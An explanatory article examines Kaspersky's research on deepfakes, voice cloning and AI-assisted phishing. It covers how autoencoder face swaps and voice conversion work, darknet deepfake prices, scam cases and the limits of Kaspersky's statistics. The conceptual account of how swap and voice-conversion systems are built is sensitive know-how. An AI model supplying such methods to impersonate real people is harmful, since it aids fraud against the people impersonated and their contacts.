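# Kaspersky's research on deepfakes, voice cloning and AI-enabled fraud

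## What does Kaspersky study, and how are faces and voices faked?

Kaspersky is a cybersecurity company founded in Moscow in 1997. It sells antivirus programs and other security products to home users, businesses and governments, and it publishes research on the criminals those products are meant to stop. Since the early 2020s, some of that research has dealt with fraud that relies on AI. Much of it concerns deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI so that a person appears to do or say something they did not. Voice cloning, which uses AI and recordings of a person to generate speech that sounds like them, is a large part of the subject. So is phishing, which uses deceptive messages, calls and websites to trick people into giving up money, passwords or other data.

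In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States because, it said, the Russian government could direct the company or obtain its customers' data. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which announced the ban in *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024), reported that Kaspersky had over 400 million users and 270,000 corporate clients worldwide.

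Several groups inside Kaspersky produce the research. The best known is the Global Research and Analysis Team (GReAT), which was founded in 2008 and has more than 35 experts, according to Kaspersky's *Global Research & Analysis Team*. GReAT is best known for its work on espionage and sabotage, such as the Stuxnet worm that attacked Iranian uranium centrifuges, but it also follows underground crime. It produced the company's 2025 findings on darknet forums. Criminals advertise goods and services on these sites, which can be reached only through anonymising software or closed membership. According to Kaspersky's overview of its expertise centres, Content Filtering Research handles phishing and spam, while Digital Footprint Intelligence monitors criminal marketplaces and messaging channels for clients. The company's data scientists work mainly in its AI Technology Research Center. Kaspersky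 (2024) describes three teams there, one of which trains models to detect phishing and spam. The centre is also responsible for showing the public what deepfakes can do. Surveys come from the company's market research centre or from outside polling firms.

Kaspersky publishes technical reports on Securelist, its research site, and covers similar topics for general readers on its blog, Kaspersky Daily. Its regional offices, including those for the United Kingdom, India, South Africa and the Middle East, also issue press releases, so the same research can appear in several versions that lead with different figures.

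### How a face swap works

The first face swaps, and many voice fakes, depend on an autoencoder, a type of neural network with two parts. The encoder compresses an input, such as a picture of a face, into a short list of numbers, and the decoder restores the picture from that list. During training, a program adjusts the network over many examples until the restored pictures differ as little as possible from the originals. Because the list is far shorter than the picture, it can hold only the information that matters most for restoring the picture.

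An ordinary autoencoder merely returns what went into it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*, describe how the original deepfake technique turned this into a swap by joining one encoder to two decoders. Suppose that a fraudster wants to appear on video with the face of a company director:

1. The fraudster collects pictures of both faces in many positions and expressions.
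2. A single encoder learns to compress the pictures of both people.
3. One decoder learns to restore only the director's pictures, and a separate decoder learns to restore only the fraudster's.
4. When training is over, the fraudster feeds a new picture of himself into the encoder but sends the resulting numbers to the director's decoder.

In symbols, the swapped picture is D_director(E(x_fraudster)), where E is the encoder, D_director is the director's decoder and x_fraudster is the new picture.

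The output shows the director's face with the fraudster's expression because both sets of pictures share one encoder. The encoder's numbers have to work for both decoders, so they come to describe what the two sets have in common, such as the angle of the head, the opening of the mouth and the direction of the light. Features specific to the director, such as the shape of the nose, are stored in the director's decoder, which has only learned to draw the director. If the numbers amount to "head turned left, mouth half open", that decoder draws the director in that pose. The software repeats this for every frame of a video.

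This training covers only one pair of people, so a fraudster must train the system again for each new victim. Later designs don't need this retraining. SimSwap, a system covered in the survey by Li and colleagues, uses a face-recognition network to convert a picture of the person to be impersonated into a numerical description of identity, then feeds that description into a general-purpose generator. Another system, MegaFS, can work from a single picture. Many of the newer systems are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones. The most recent are diffusion models, which learn to recover an image from random noise and currently give the most realistic results.

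Face reenactment, a related technique, keeps the identity of the person in a photograph but makes the face move, using the pose and expression from someone else's picture. Both techniques produce deepfakes, and a viewer who sees only the finished video may be unable to tell which one the maker used.

### Voice conversion and speech from text

Voice conversion changes a recording of one person's speech so that the same words come out in another person's voice. The Kaspersky Daily article *Don’t believe your ears* (2023) explains it using a rearranged autoencoder with two encoders and one decoder. A content encoder extracts what the fraudster said, and a speaker encoder extracts the characteristics of the director's voice from a separate recording. The decoder combines the two to produce the fraudster's words with the director's timbre, the tone colour that distinguishes one voice from another.

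Qian, Zhang and colleagues introduced essentially this design in *AUTOVC* (2019). *RT-VC* (2025) places it among the earliest methods for imitating a speaker whose voice was not in the training data. The converted speech is D(E_c(fraudster's speech), E_s(director's speech)), where E_c is the content encoder, E_s is the speaker encoder and D is the decoder.

Nobody has recordings of the fraudster speaking in the director's voice, so the system is trained without any examples of conversion. During training, both encoders receive speech from the same person, and the decoder only has to rebuild that speech. The method depends on the size of the content code, which acts as a bottleneck. A code that is too large lets through traces of the original voice, which spoil the later conversion, while one that is too small loses some of the words as well. At the right size, the code holds the words and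 intonation but not the voice, so the decoder has to take the voice from the speaker encoder.

AUTOVC represents sound as 80 numbers for each short time step, and the content code compresses these to the equivalent of only two. The speaker encoder sums up a voice in 256 numbers. Qian and colleagues had trained it beforehand on 3,549 speakers to produce similar numbers for recordings of the same person and dissimilar numbers for recordings of different people. To convert a voice, the user replaces the fraudster's 256 numbers with the director's. The decoder then combines the words with the director's voice, using the same process it learned in training.

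In practice the separation is imperfect. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, notes that traces of the source speaker can leak into the result and that every system works better for some pairs of voices than for others. Many newer systems supplement the bottleneck with an encoder from speech recognition, which picks out the speech sounds directly. Rhythm and intonation remain hard to separate because they depend on both the sentence and the speaker. Systems usually copy the length of each sound from the source and shift the pitch into the target's range. A converted call may therefore combine the director's timbre with much of the fraudster's delivery.

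Text-to-speech starts from typed words and needs no human speaker at the time of use. Usually, a first module converts the text into a pronounceable form, for example by writing out a price in words. An acoustic model then predicts how the sentence should sound, and a third module generates the sound wave. The text alone doesn't specify which word to stress or how quickly to speak. Recent systems choose one plausible reading out of many, which makes them more natural but, as King points out, also less predictable. To imitate a particular person, the user supplies a sample of that person's speech along with the text. According to Kaspersky in 2023, users of the commercial platform ElevenLabs uploaded about five minutes of recordings, typed the words and received the speech. Microsoft already had a research model that needed three seconds of recorded speech.

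The terms for faking voices overlap. Speech researchers tend to reserve "voice cloning" for text-to-speech, and *Voice Cloning* (2025), a survey of the field, defines it as adapting a text-to-speech system to new speakers. Kaspersky's 2023 article uses "voice conversion" as the general name and reserves "cloning" for a full digital copy of a voice. Discussions of fraud commonly use "voice cloning" for both methods, which is reasonable because a person answering the phone cannot know how the caller made the voice. The method still matters to the caller, because text-to-speech suits voice messages and scripted automated calls, while conversion lets an impostor improvise and answer questions.

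### Prepared recordings and live swaps

A fraudster who prepares a recording in advance can take as long as necessary and send only the best attempt. In a real-time deepfake, software replaces a face or voice during a call, so it has to process each frame or fragment of speech as it arrives, and the victim sees or hears any mistakes.

This rules out some designs, such as the original AUTOVC, whose content encoder processes an utterance backwards as well as forwards and so needs the end of a sentence before it can convert the beginning. A live converter can use only the sound that has already arrived. King cites StreamVC, a 2024 system, as one that works this way. For faces, researchers have built lightweight networks such as MobileFaceSwap, which Li and colleagues include among methods suitable for real-time use on small devices.

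Kaspersky's view of live fakes has changed. In 2023 it expected the demand for computing power to keep the technology in the hands of large corporations. By September 2025 it was reporting advertisements for face swaps during video calls (Kaspersky, 2025). In its January 2026 predictions, Kaspersky (2026) wrote that almost anyone can make a prepared deepfake of middling quality in a few clicks, but that live swaps still take more advanced technical skills to set up and are unlikely to be widely adopted. It now sees the obstacle as skill rather than hardware, which fits better with the existence of face-swapping networks small enough for a phone.

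### Where Kaspersky's evidence comes from

Kaspersky supports its statements about AI and fraud with advertisements from criminal forums, descriptions of scams, counts of blocked links and surveys. These kinds of evidence differ a good deal in what they can establish.

GReAT analysed advertisements on Russian- and English-language platforms and reported what sellers were offering. Prices have ranged from $30 for a voice message to $20,000 a minute. An advertisement can show what a seller offers and at what price, but not that the service works, that anybody bought it or that a victim lost money. Kaspersky warned that many of the advertisements were quite likely scams aimed at the buyers.

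Securelist's *New trends in phishing and scams* mostly describes scams, including fake celebrity giveaways, dating-site chatbots and automated calls from supposed bank staff. It provides screenshots but no totals. Such descriptions can show how a scheme works, but not how common it is. They also can't show that AI was involved unless somebody has examined the message or recording.

Kaspersky counts a blocked link when its software stops a customer from opening a page that the company has classed as fraudulent. These counts can show how often this happened among Kaspersky's customers, but not how many of the pages or messages criminals had made with AI. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. TechRadar's *AI-powered phishing attacks are on the rise and getting smarter* observed that a rise in blocked clicks need not mean a rise in attacks, because more customers or better detection could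 have the same effect. Kaspersky has also counted different things, using clicks on phishing links in one release and "phishing and scam attempts" in another. Kaspersky's *Phishing evolves with AI and stealth* (2025) opens with such a count and then turns to deepfakes and voice cloning, so a hasty reader could mistake the number for a measure of AI-enabled fraud. The Securelist report on the same research gives no such count.

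Kaspersky's market research centre surveyed 7,200 people in 18 countries for *More than a half of users encountered fraud or scam online* (2026). The polling firm Censuswide surveyed 2,806 victims of messaging scams for Kaspersky's *AI-powered scams impersonating everyday brands are costing consumers money and destroying trust*. Surveys can show what people remember and believe, including whether they think a scammer used AI on them, but they can't verify those memories and beliefs.

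The company also has a commercial interest in how serious these threats appear, and its press releases usually end by recommending its own products. The release on deepfake advertisements recommends Kaspersky Threat Intelligence and the company's training platform for employees. *Gone in 60 seconds* (2026), a Kaspersky release about messaging scams, recommends the company's security suite, password manager and brand-monitoring service. Kaspersky also used the 18-country survey to announce a new "Scam Protection" section in its apps. The Securelist report on phishing and the January 2026 predictions are exceptions and recommend no product. But the press releases reach a wider public, and some leave out details that an outsider would need to check the headline. The one on deepfake advertisements, for example, does not say how many advertisements GReAT found or name the forums.

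## What do deepfakes cost on darknet forums, and did prices fall 400-fold?

Kaspersky has published two studies of deepfake services on darknet forums. In May 2023 it reported prices of $300 to $20,000 per minute of video. In September 2025 it reported prices starting at $50 and announced that deepfake services had become 400 times cheaper. The two sets of prices come from advertisements for different services, so the factor of 400 doesn't measure a fall in the price of any one service.

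### The 2023 study

Kaspersky's blog post *How real is deepfake threat?* gives the fullest account of the first study. The researchers called their method "digital ethnography", which here meant reading what criminals wrote on their own forums. They used Digital Footprint Intelligence, which combines automated searches with reading by analysts, to find posts about making deepfakes. They concentrated on offers from that year and "manually collected some of the shiniest examples".

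This method is a reasonable way to learn what kinds of service exist, but it can't establish a typical price. Analysts who pick out striking offers tend to collect the extremes, and Kaspersky published neither an average nor the number of posts behind its range. Kaspersky's regional press release *A spike in demand* (2023) described the range as estimates by the company's experts and gave only the top price in its headline.

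Kaspersky also found that demand for deepfakes far exceeded supply. Buyers were posting requests for someone who could make high-quality video, with perfect sound and no lag between voice and picture, even though anyone could download tools for making deepfakes. The company didn't count requests or offers, so the size of the gap is unknown. It also didn't publish an earlier measurement that would show a "spike". It is easier to accept that some demand existed, because another security company, Trend Micro, had already seen forum users looking for "deepfake specialists" in 2020 and early 2021 (*How Underground Groups Use Stolen Identities and Deepfakes*).

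Kaspersky said prices varied widely with the complexity of the job, the quality of the result and sometimes the fame of the person imitated. The top price, $20,000 per minute, matches a single offer Kaspersky described for a video of Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The seller promised to synthesise both voice and picture, rather than dub an existing video, and to deliver it in English in less than two weeks.

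Another seller specialised in fake cryptocurrency giveaways, in which fraudsters use footage of a celebrity in a supposedly live broadcast and promise to double any cryptocurrency that viewers send. The seller displayed a ready-made payment page for each victim to send between 2,500 and 1,000,000 XRP, a cryptocurrency. Kaspersky (2023) concluded in its main press release that a victim could lose from $1,000 to $460,000. Those figures appear to be the requested amounts converted into dollars, since the upper figure implies a rate of 46 cents per XRP, which would make 2,500 XRP worth $1,150. Kaspersky didn't report that anybody had paid these amounts.

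The researchers also found sellers offering to make sexual deepfakes, which buyers can use for revenge, harassment or blackmail. Some published tutorials on making them. Kaspersky gave no separate price for these. One buyer wanted a video that would pass the face check at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Trend Micro had found forum users discussing the same aim since 2021. These posts are good evidence of what criminals wanted, but they don't prove that a deepfake ever passed the check.

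### The 2025 advertisements

On the Russian- and English-language platforms in the second study, GReAT found sellers offering to replace faces and voices in real time. Kaspersky reported that prices started at $50 for fake videos and $30 for voice messages, and rose with the length and complexity of the content. Sellers offered face swaps during video calls, face replacement for identity checks and software that replaces a device's camera feed with another picture. Some claimed that their software could match a person's facial expressions to a text, even in a foreign language, or adjust a cloned voice to convey a particular emotion.

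It is unclear which of these services the starting prices apply to. Kaspersky presented them all as real-time deepfakes, but a voice message is a recording, and a "fake video" may be one too. A buyer who paid $50 might have received a short clip, a session with an operator or software.

The headline about falling prices depends on the cheapest advertisement, but Kaspersky warned that many of the advertisements were probably scams on the buyers. A seller who never intends to deliver has no costs to cover and can ask whatever price will attract the most customers. If such sellers were common, the cheapest advertisements would be among the least reliable.

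### Where the factor of 400 comes from

Kaspersky did not show how it arrived at 400, and Kaspersky (2025) used the same figure in a South African release two days later. The number does, however, match the highest price in the first study divided by the lowest video price in the second:

$20,000 ÷ $50 = 400

Red Hot Cyber's *$50 Deepfakes* (2025) also compared the new starting price of $50 with the 2023 price of up to $20,000 for a minute of video.

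Dividing the top of one price range by the bottom of another would produce a large number even if no price had changed. In the 2023 study alone, the highest price, $20,000, was about 67 times the lowest, $300. The $20,000 offer was for a custom video of a celebrity, and the $300 offer presumably was not.

Comparing the lowest price in each study gives a much smaller factor:

$300 ÷ $50 = 6

Even this is doubtful, because the $300 bought a minute of recorded video, while Kaspersky gave no unit for the $50. If the $50 bought a ten-second clip, the price per minute would be $300, the same as in 2023. If it bought an hour of live face-swapping, a minute would cost about 83 cents, and the lowest price would have fallen by a factor of 360.

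The lowest price found also depends on how many advertisements the researchers read, since a longer search is more likely to turn up an unusually cheap offer. To measure a change in price, they would have needed to compare typical prices over time for the same kind of service, at the same length and quality. Prices that buyers actually paid would be better evidence than advertised prices. Deepfakes may well have become much cheaper between 2023 and 2025, as the software improved and became easier to use, but the two studies cannot show by how much.

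### Prices before and after Kaspersky's studies

An older offer makes the choice of starting point look even more important. In *Deepfakes service reveals cybercriminal demand* (9 September 2020), the London law firm Mishcon de Reya reported that a user of a hacking forum with over four million members was offering face-swapped video for $20 per minute. This was more than two and a half years before Kaspersky's first study. The seller had a relatively good reputation, but nobody had yet reviewed the service. The seller said that a video usually took four days, given suitable training data.

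Compared with that offer, the lowest price had risen 15-fold by 2023, from $20 to $300 per minute. This rise measures the market no better than the 400-fold fall does, because it compares one unreviewed advertisement on a low-level forum with a set of hand-picked examples. But the advertisement does show that cheap offers existed well before 2025 and that $300 was not the lowest price ever asked.

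Kaspersky does not seem to have published a newer price since September 2025. In July 2026 it was still giving $50 and $30 as current starting prices, according to the Thai newspaper bangkokbiznews (2026). In December 2026 Kaspersky's darknet analysts said that criminals had begun actively selling AI tools that year and that demand had grown for models without built-in restrictions (CNews, *Распространение вредоносных ИИ-инструментов и трансформация методов хактивистов*, 2026). They expected more such sales in 2027, including ready-made AI agents and phishing kits that would make some attacks faster and cheaper. ПРАЙМ's report on that forecast, *Хакеры в 2027 году начнут осваивать все более сложные методы атак* (2026), gives no deepfake prices.

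In January 2026, Biometric Update reported that developers charged $10 to $50 for a deepfake image service, while some companies rented face-swapping software to criminals for $1,000 to $10,000. The rental prices are 20 to 200 times Kaspersky's $50. They may be for better software or longer use, but they are a reason to doubt that $50 was the going rate for a dependable live swap.

In November 2026 the Russian technology site CNews reported another steep fall in the cost of deepfakes, this time 100-fold in two years. Its article, *Дипфейки для обмана пользователей мошенниками стали массовыми* (2026), took the claim from the newspaper *Izvestia*, which had relied on the founder of a legal aid agency and an independent cryptocurrency investigator. The investigator said that a high-quality fake could once cost more than $500, whereas a single deepfake now costs $5 or less to generate. The comparison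 is again between a demanding job and what may be a simple one, and the cost of generating a fake is not the price a forum seller charges.

| Date | Source | What the price covers | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Mishcon de Reya | Face-swapped video | $20 per minute |
| May 2023 | Kaspersky | Deepfake video, made to order or ready-made | $300 to $20,000 per minute |
| September 2025 | Kaspersky | "Fake videos" | From $50, unit not given |
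| September 2025 | Kaspersky | "Voice messages" | From $30, unit not given |
| January 2026 | Biometric Update | Deepfake image service | $10 to $50 |
| January 2026 | Biometric Update | Rented face-swapping software | $1,000 to $10,000 |
| November 2026 | CNews | Generating a single deepfake | $5 or less |

There is more evidence about the market's growth than about its prices. The Russian security provider RED Security analysed more than 700,000 advertisements posted on underground forums between October 2025 and October 2026. Offers of AI tools for attacks and fraud rose about fivefold in a year, according to CNews' *На теневых форумах за год в пять раз выросло число предложений ИИ-инструментов* (2026), and deepfake creation was one of the most common categories, at 25%. A count this large is better evidence of a trend than a few chosen examples, but it measures advertisements, including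 any posted by sellers who were defrauding their customers.

### Why the price matters to Kaspersky's view of risk

In 2023 Kaspersky treated the cost of deepfakes as a main reason not to expect many attacks. Its security expert Dmitry Anikin said that a company's chance of facing a fake video that could damage its reputation remained "extremely low", because deepfakes were expensive and few attackers could make a good one. He thought such an attack would be very serious if it did occur. The article that quoted him, CIO Africa's *Top 3 Deepfake Threat Scenarios Users Face In 2023*, also gave Kaspersky's view that deepfakes in general were an extremely rare threat and that few buyers could afford them. In another text, carried by Zawya, Kaspersky said that the time and effort needed often outweighed the potential rewards.

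The CIO Africa article also stated that the price of one minute "can start from" $20,000, but that was the top of Kaspersky's range, which started at $300. The $20,000 figure helped make deepfakes look unaffordable in 2023, and two years later it made the fall in price look enormous.

How much the price of deepfakes protects people depends on the scam. In the fake giveaway, the smallest payment requested was worth roughly $1,000, so a fraudster who bought one minute of video would recover the money from 20 such payments at a price of $20,000, or from a single payment at $300. Because one broadcast can reach thousands of viewers, even the 2023 prices were not much of a barrier to this kind of fraud. They gave better protection to an ordinary person, because a criminal would have to buy a fake just to deceive that one target. If a convincing fake really costs $50, much of this protection is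 gone.

Kaspersky's January 2026 predictions were more cautious than its September headline, which had called deepfake services "more accessible". Kaspersky expected that only advanced users would keep using live deepfakes, because setting them up takes skill. But it expected them to become more dangerous in targeted attacks, because they were becoming more realistic and attackers could feed them into a call through a virtual camera.

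The two statements are hard to reconcile if the advertisements were genuine. Buyers of a service rely on the seller's skill, so if a criminal could buy a working live swap for $50, difficult setup would be a weak reason to expect few users. The forecast makes more sense if many of the offers were scams, as Kaspersky suspected, or if the sellers supplied software and left the buyers to make it work.

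In an article for Fortune (2025), the deepfake researcher Siwei Lyu judged that fakes were already good enough to fool non-experts on low-resolution video calls. This doesn't directly contradict Kaspersky, because Lyu was judging how convincing fakes are and Kaspersky how hard they are to set up. A live swap can be difficult to set up and still fool people once it is running.

By November 2026 Kaspersky no longer described deepfake attacks as rare. It said they made up 11% of reported cybersecurity incidents worldwide and 21% in Vietnam, according to VietNamNet's *Deepfake attacks in Vietnam nearly double global average* (2026). These are shares of reported incidents, so they don't measure how likely a particular company or person is to be attacked. They also don't show whether lower prices caused the change. In December, *How AI is driving cybersecurity trends in 2027* (Gibson, 2026) listed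 seven AI trends that Kaspersky expected for 2027, and deepfakes were not among them. The company's forecast for 2026 had opened with three predictions about deepfakes, but the new list dealt mainly with software vulnerabilities, unreviewed code and attacks run by AI agents.

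## How do fraudsters use cloned voices and AI-written messages, and how often?

Kaspersky has described fraudsters using AI to imitate a boss or a child on the phone, pose as a bank in automated calls, write messages and build websites. It can rarely prove that a particular call or message involved AI. Its largest published totals, hundreds of millions of blocked links and $219.9 billion in possible losses, don't measure AI-enabled fraud.

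### Calls in a familiar voice

In the oldest case, from 2019, the chief executive of a UK energy firm took a call from a man he believed to be his boss at the German parent company, and sent €220,000 to a supplier as the caller asked. The caller rang back to say that the parent company had already refunded the money, then rang a third time to request another transfer. According to Kaspersky, the chief executive recognised his boss's accent, tone and manner of speaking each time. He withheld the second payment only because the scammer had called from an Austrian number.

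Kaspersky treats the 2019 call as a deepfake, although it acknowledged that nobody knew which software the caller had used. The case is also hard to reconcile with Kaspersky's view in 2023 that live fakes needed resources only large corporations had. The caller held a conversation, so he either had a live system in 2019, played prepared phrases or was a good mimic. Kaspersky mentions no examination of a recording that would settle the question. Its account of a 2020 fraud against an unnamed Japanese company is even less detailed. It puts the loss at up to $35 million but notes that investigators had not disclosed the total.

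In spring 2023 a woman in Arizona heard what sounded like her 15-year-old daughter begging for help. A man then came on the line and demanded a ransom while the screams continued behind him. The mother soon found out that her daughter was safe, but she remained certain that the voice had been her daughter's. Kaspersky said that nobody could fully prove the scammers had cloned it, because a bad line, shock and the mother's imagination might have produced the same effect.

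Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still could not tell these explanations apart three years later. Its *Week 31* (2026) describes regular reports of "shock calls", in which a supposed police officer tells a parent that their son or daughter has been in a serious accident and briefly puts the distressed child on the phone. Many parents are convinced they heard their own child, but a few sobbed words are fairly easy to fake with either a cloned voice or an actor.

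Kaspersky was less cautious about a similar call in Florida. According to its *How phishers and scammers use AI* (2025), a woman lost $15,000 to scammers who used "a realistic deepfake" of her daughter crying after a supposed car accident. The account doesn't explain how anyone ruled out an actor, so it is no better evidence of cloning than the Arizona case.

Kaspersky has changed its view of how likely live calls in cloned voices are. In 2023 it knew of no mass cases of voice-changing scams. Its data scientist Dmitry Anikin expected attackers to try imitating relatives live to extract money, but he called this "not realistic for now" because good fakes took too many resources. In 2025 the company reported that scammers were generating deepfakes for live audio and video calls. Its current guide, *AI voice and deepfake scams*, describes callers who answer naturally in a cloned voice and calls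 the cloning technology "fast and scalable".

That guide is hard to reconcile with Kaspersky's January 2026 forecast that wide adoption of live swaps was unlikely. Evidence from Switzerland supports the forecast. The Swiss NCSC said in August 2026 that about ten seconds of audio was enough to clone a voice convincingly, yet it had received only a few reports of scams using the technology and regarded them as isolated cases. It reasoned that scammers adopt a technique only when it is profitable, and that live fakes still take enough manual work to limit them to lucrative targets. The NCSC sees only what people report in one small country, but unlike Kaspersky, it does not sell security software.

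Kaspersky also knew of no case in which scammers had cloned a voice from a brief "hello" on a silent call. In 2023 it had dismissed a similar fear, that fraudsters could use a recorded "yes", saying that cloning took about five minutes of audio. Cloning no longer needs that much, but the fear still appears unfounded, since scammers can get plenty of longer recordings from social media without calling anyone.

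### Automated calls from the bank

Automated calls don't need to imitate anyone the victim knows. The phone shows what looks like the bank's number, and an artificial voice says that somebody has tried to get into the account. It then tells the victim to protect the money by reading out the code that has just arrived by text message. The code is a one-time password that the fraudster needs to log in to the victim's account or approve a payment.

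Securelist said in August 2025 that such calls had recently become widespread, but gave no number. This is easier to believe than a similar claim about calls that clone a relative's voice, because the fraudster can use any synthetic voice, needs no recordings, and can reuse the same script for everyone. Kaspersky pointed out that many legitimate companies use automated voice assistants, so an artificial voice may not arouse suspicion.

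People can run much the same fraud without AI. In one scheme that Securelist described, the victim receives a text with a meaningless code and gives it to a caller who claims to be delivering flowers. A second caller, posing as a government official, then tells the victim that they have just fallen for a phishing attack. The frightened victim reveals a real code. The scheme depends on the order of the calls, and two people with telephones could carry it out.

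### What AI adds to phishing

Bad grammar, wrong names and broken formatting used to make phishing messages easy to recognize. Securelist reported that criminals now use language models to write messages that closely resemble genuine ones. They also use AI tools to gather facts about their targets from news sites, company pages and social media. An employee may then receive an email that appears to come from the personnel department and mentions real internal procedures. Someone else may get a video call from an apparent friend who knows things an outsider shouldn't.

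In romance scams, the victim meets an attractive stranger online and chats with them for weeks or months. The conversation gradually turns from flirting to a supposedly promising investment, often in cryptocurrency, and ends once the victim has paid. The stranger may be a chatbot holding many conversations at once, with generated voice messages and pictures to support the story. Scam compounds in Southeast Asia once employed thousands of people to do this work, and Kaspersky said the scams now rely increasingly on AI. It didn't say how many of the conversations are automated.

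Fraudsters also use AI to build the websites that many messages link to. Some are nearly perfect copies of a real company's site, while others are crude templates. Securelist found sign-in forms for brands that don't offer customer sign-in. Such mistakes suggest that nobody checked the page before using it, which makes sense if another page costs almost nothing to produce.

The same report described a change in what thieves want, with targets including faces, voiceprints, handwritten signatures and accounts with electronic signature services such as DocuSign. A fraudulent page may capture a visitor's face by asking them to turn on the camera to verify an account with a classified-advertising service. Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* also reported a surge that year in fake identity checks that asked for photographs of a passport or a face, sometimes from several angles. Victims cannot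 change their faces as they would a stolen password. The theft itself needs no AI, because an ordinary web form can collect all this, although photographs from several angles would be useful to anyone preparing a face swap.

### Traces of language models in scam pages

Readers can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote a well-written phishing page, though a careless scammer may have left traces of the machine. Kaspersky's researchers collected examples in 2024 for *Loose-lipped neural networks and lazy scammers*. One page offering help with a cryptocurrency account included, in the middle of the instructions, an apology that "as an AI language model" the writer could not provide specific articles. Another contained an apology for a previous response that had missed the required word count. The researchers thought a program had probably been checking the length of each text and requesting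 longer ones, because a person formatting the page would be unlikely to leave the apology in.

Some pages gave the model's knowledge cutoff date, such as September 2021 or January 2023. Kaspersky suggested using these dates to estimate when scammers had created the pages and how long a campaign had lasted. A cutoff date can only show the earliest time a page could have been written, since people go on using a model long after its training data ends. The researchers also looked for words and phrases that OpenAI's models often use, such as "delve" and "ever-evolving world", but acknowledged that these don't prove a model wrote the text, since people use them too.

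The apologies and refusals are much stronger evidence, because a human scammer has no reason to write them. They show that some fraudsters were publishing a language model's output without reading it, but not how many. CXO Insight ME, which carried the company's announcement, said only that the experts had analysed "a sample of resources" and that most of the phishing examples targeted users of cryptocurrency exchanges and wallets. Even a full count would have missed scammers who deleted the apologies. The researchers expected the method to become less useful, since software can replace telltale phrases automatically and other models may write differently.

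### What the blocked links measure

In August 2025 Kaspersky announced that it had blocked over 142 million clicks on phishing links in the second quarter, 3.3% more than in the first. In June 2026 it reported over 140 million blocked "phishing and scam attempts" for the first quarter of that year. Neither figure separates attacks made with AI from the rest, and nor do the company's other counts of blocked links.

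The annual totals give these quarters some context. They come from Kaspersky (2025), Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2024* and the review of 2025.

| Period | Number blocked | Kaspersky's description |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Nearly 710 million | Phishing attempts |
| 2024 | 893,216,170 | Attempts to follow phishing links |
| 2025 | 554,002,207 | Attempts to follow phishing links |
| April to June 2025 | Over 142 million | Phishing link clicks |
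| January to March 2026 | Over 140 million | Phishing and scam attempts |

The annual total of blocked attempts rose by 26% in 2024 and then fell by 38% in 2025, when Kaspersky described AI as transforming phishing. The quarterly average for 2025 was about 138.5 million, so both of the announced quarters were ordinary. The 3.3% rise is not good evidence of AI's use, because the same reasoning would count the much larger annual fall as evidence against it.

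Several things could explain the fall in phishing clicks that Kaspersky recorded in 2025. The company observed fewer mass attacks and less use of schemes that redirect victims from one page to another, which would reduce the number of clicks. The United States had also banned sales of its software in mid-2024, which may have left it with fewer devices to protect. The *Phishing Activity Trends Report* from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, shows almost no change in the number of attacks, with 3.76 million in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025. The APWG counts attacks rather than clicks, so the two series can differ and both be right.

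Counts of blocked links also leave out many of the frauds in which AI might matter most. Someone can be deceived by a cloned voice on the phone, or persuaded by a chatbot to make a bank transfer, without clicking a link. Kaspersky's spam expert Roman Dedenok said in early 2026 that generative AI had "significantly amplified" the threat from phishing emails. His judgement may be right, but these counts can't confirm it.

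### What victims believe about AI

In April 2026, Censuswide surveyed 2,806 victims of messaging scams for Kaspersky. They were aged 16 to 61 and lived in 12 countries: the United States, eight European countries, Morocco, Senegal and Ivory Coast. According to IDM's *AI Supercharges Messaging Scams, Global Study Warns*, the study examined what happens after a scam message arrives rather than how often scams occur.

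Kaspersky's *The great messaging heist targeting your wallet* reports an average loss of $733, ranging from $393 in Senegal to $1,369 in Germany. A few large losses probably raise the average well above the typical loss, since 36% of victims lost less than $135 and only 11% lost more than $1,350. In 52% of cases, less than 30 minutes passed between the first contact and the victim handing over money or data, and one scam in seven took under five minutes. The published results contain no figure that supports the UK press release's headline, "Gone in 60 seconds". These speeds fit fake delivery notices, the most common scam in the survey at 38%, much better than romance scams that a chatbot keeps up for months.

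Two-thirds of the victims (66%) believed that the scammers had used AI against them. An earlier release gave 64.5%, with no explanation for the difference. About 42% cited AI-written messages, 31% generated or cloned voices, and 25% deepfake images or videos. Kaspersky presented the overall figure as what victims believed, but then wrote that 25% of them "encountered" deepfakes, which treats their belief as confirmed.

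Victims are poorly placed to judge whether a fraudster used AI. A fluent message could come from a language model or a competent writer. According to IDM's summary, the full survey report also cites researchers who say that voice cloning has crossed an "indistinguishable threshold". The phrase appears in the headline of Lyu (2025), *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*. If good clones now sound exactly like the real person, victims can't have recognised them by ear. They may have inferred the cloning afterwards, on learning that the daughter or the boss had never called, but the mother in Arizona could have reasoned the same way.

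The figure is far lower in the FBI's complaint records. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted references to AI for the first time in its report on 2025, and found them in 22,364 of 1,008,597 complaints (2.2%). These complaints accounted for $893 million of $20.877 billion in losses (4.3%), according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million*. The FBI said its AI figures might be too low, iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reported.

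The gap between 66% and 2.2% is largely due to how the figures were collected. The survey covered only messaging scams and recorded whether victims thought AI was used, whereas the FBI's figure covers all kinds of internet crime, and many complainants may not have thought to mention AI. Losses reported to the FBI are also larger, averaging about $20,700 per complaint, 28 times the survey's average. Only 24% of the surveyed victims had gone to the police. So the FBI's share is probably too low for messaging scams, and the survey's share is an upper bound only if few victims failed to notice AI.

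In the survey, 52% of the scams had happened in the previous five months, which Kaspersky called "a sign that exposure is accelerating". But a later release refers to each victim's most recent incident. If the survey asked about that incident, the answers would cluster near the survey date even if scams were happening at a steady rate. Repeat victims would strengthen this effect, and 28% of the respondents had been scammed three or more times.

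### The $219.9 billion estimate

The largest figure in this research comes from a short multiplication. Kaspersky supposed that 10% of the world's three billion users of messaging apps had fallen victim and had each lost the average amount:

3,000,000,000 × 10% × $733 = $219.9 billion

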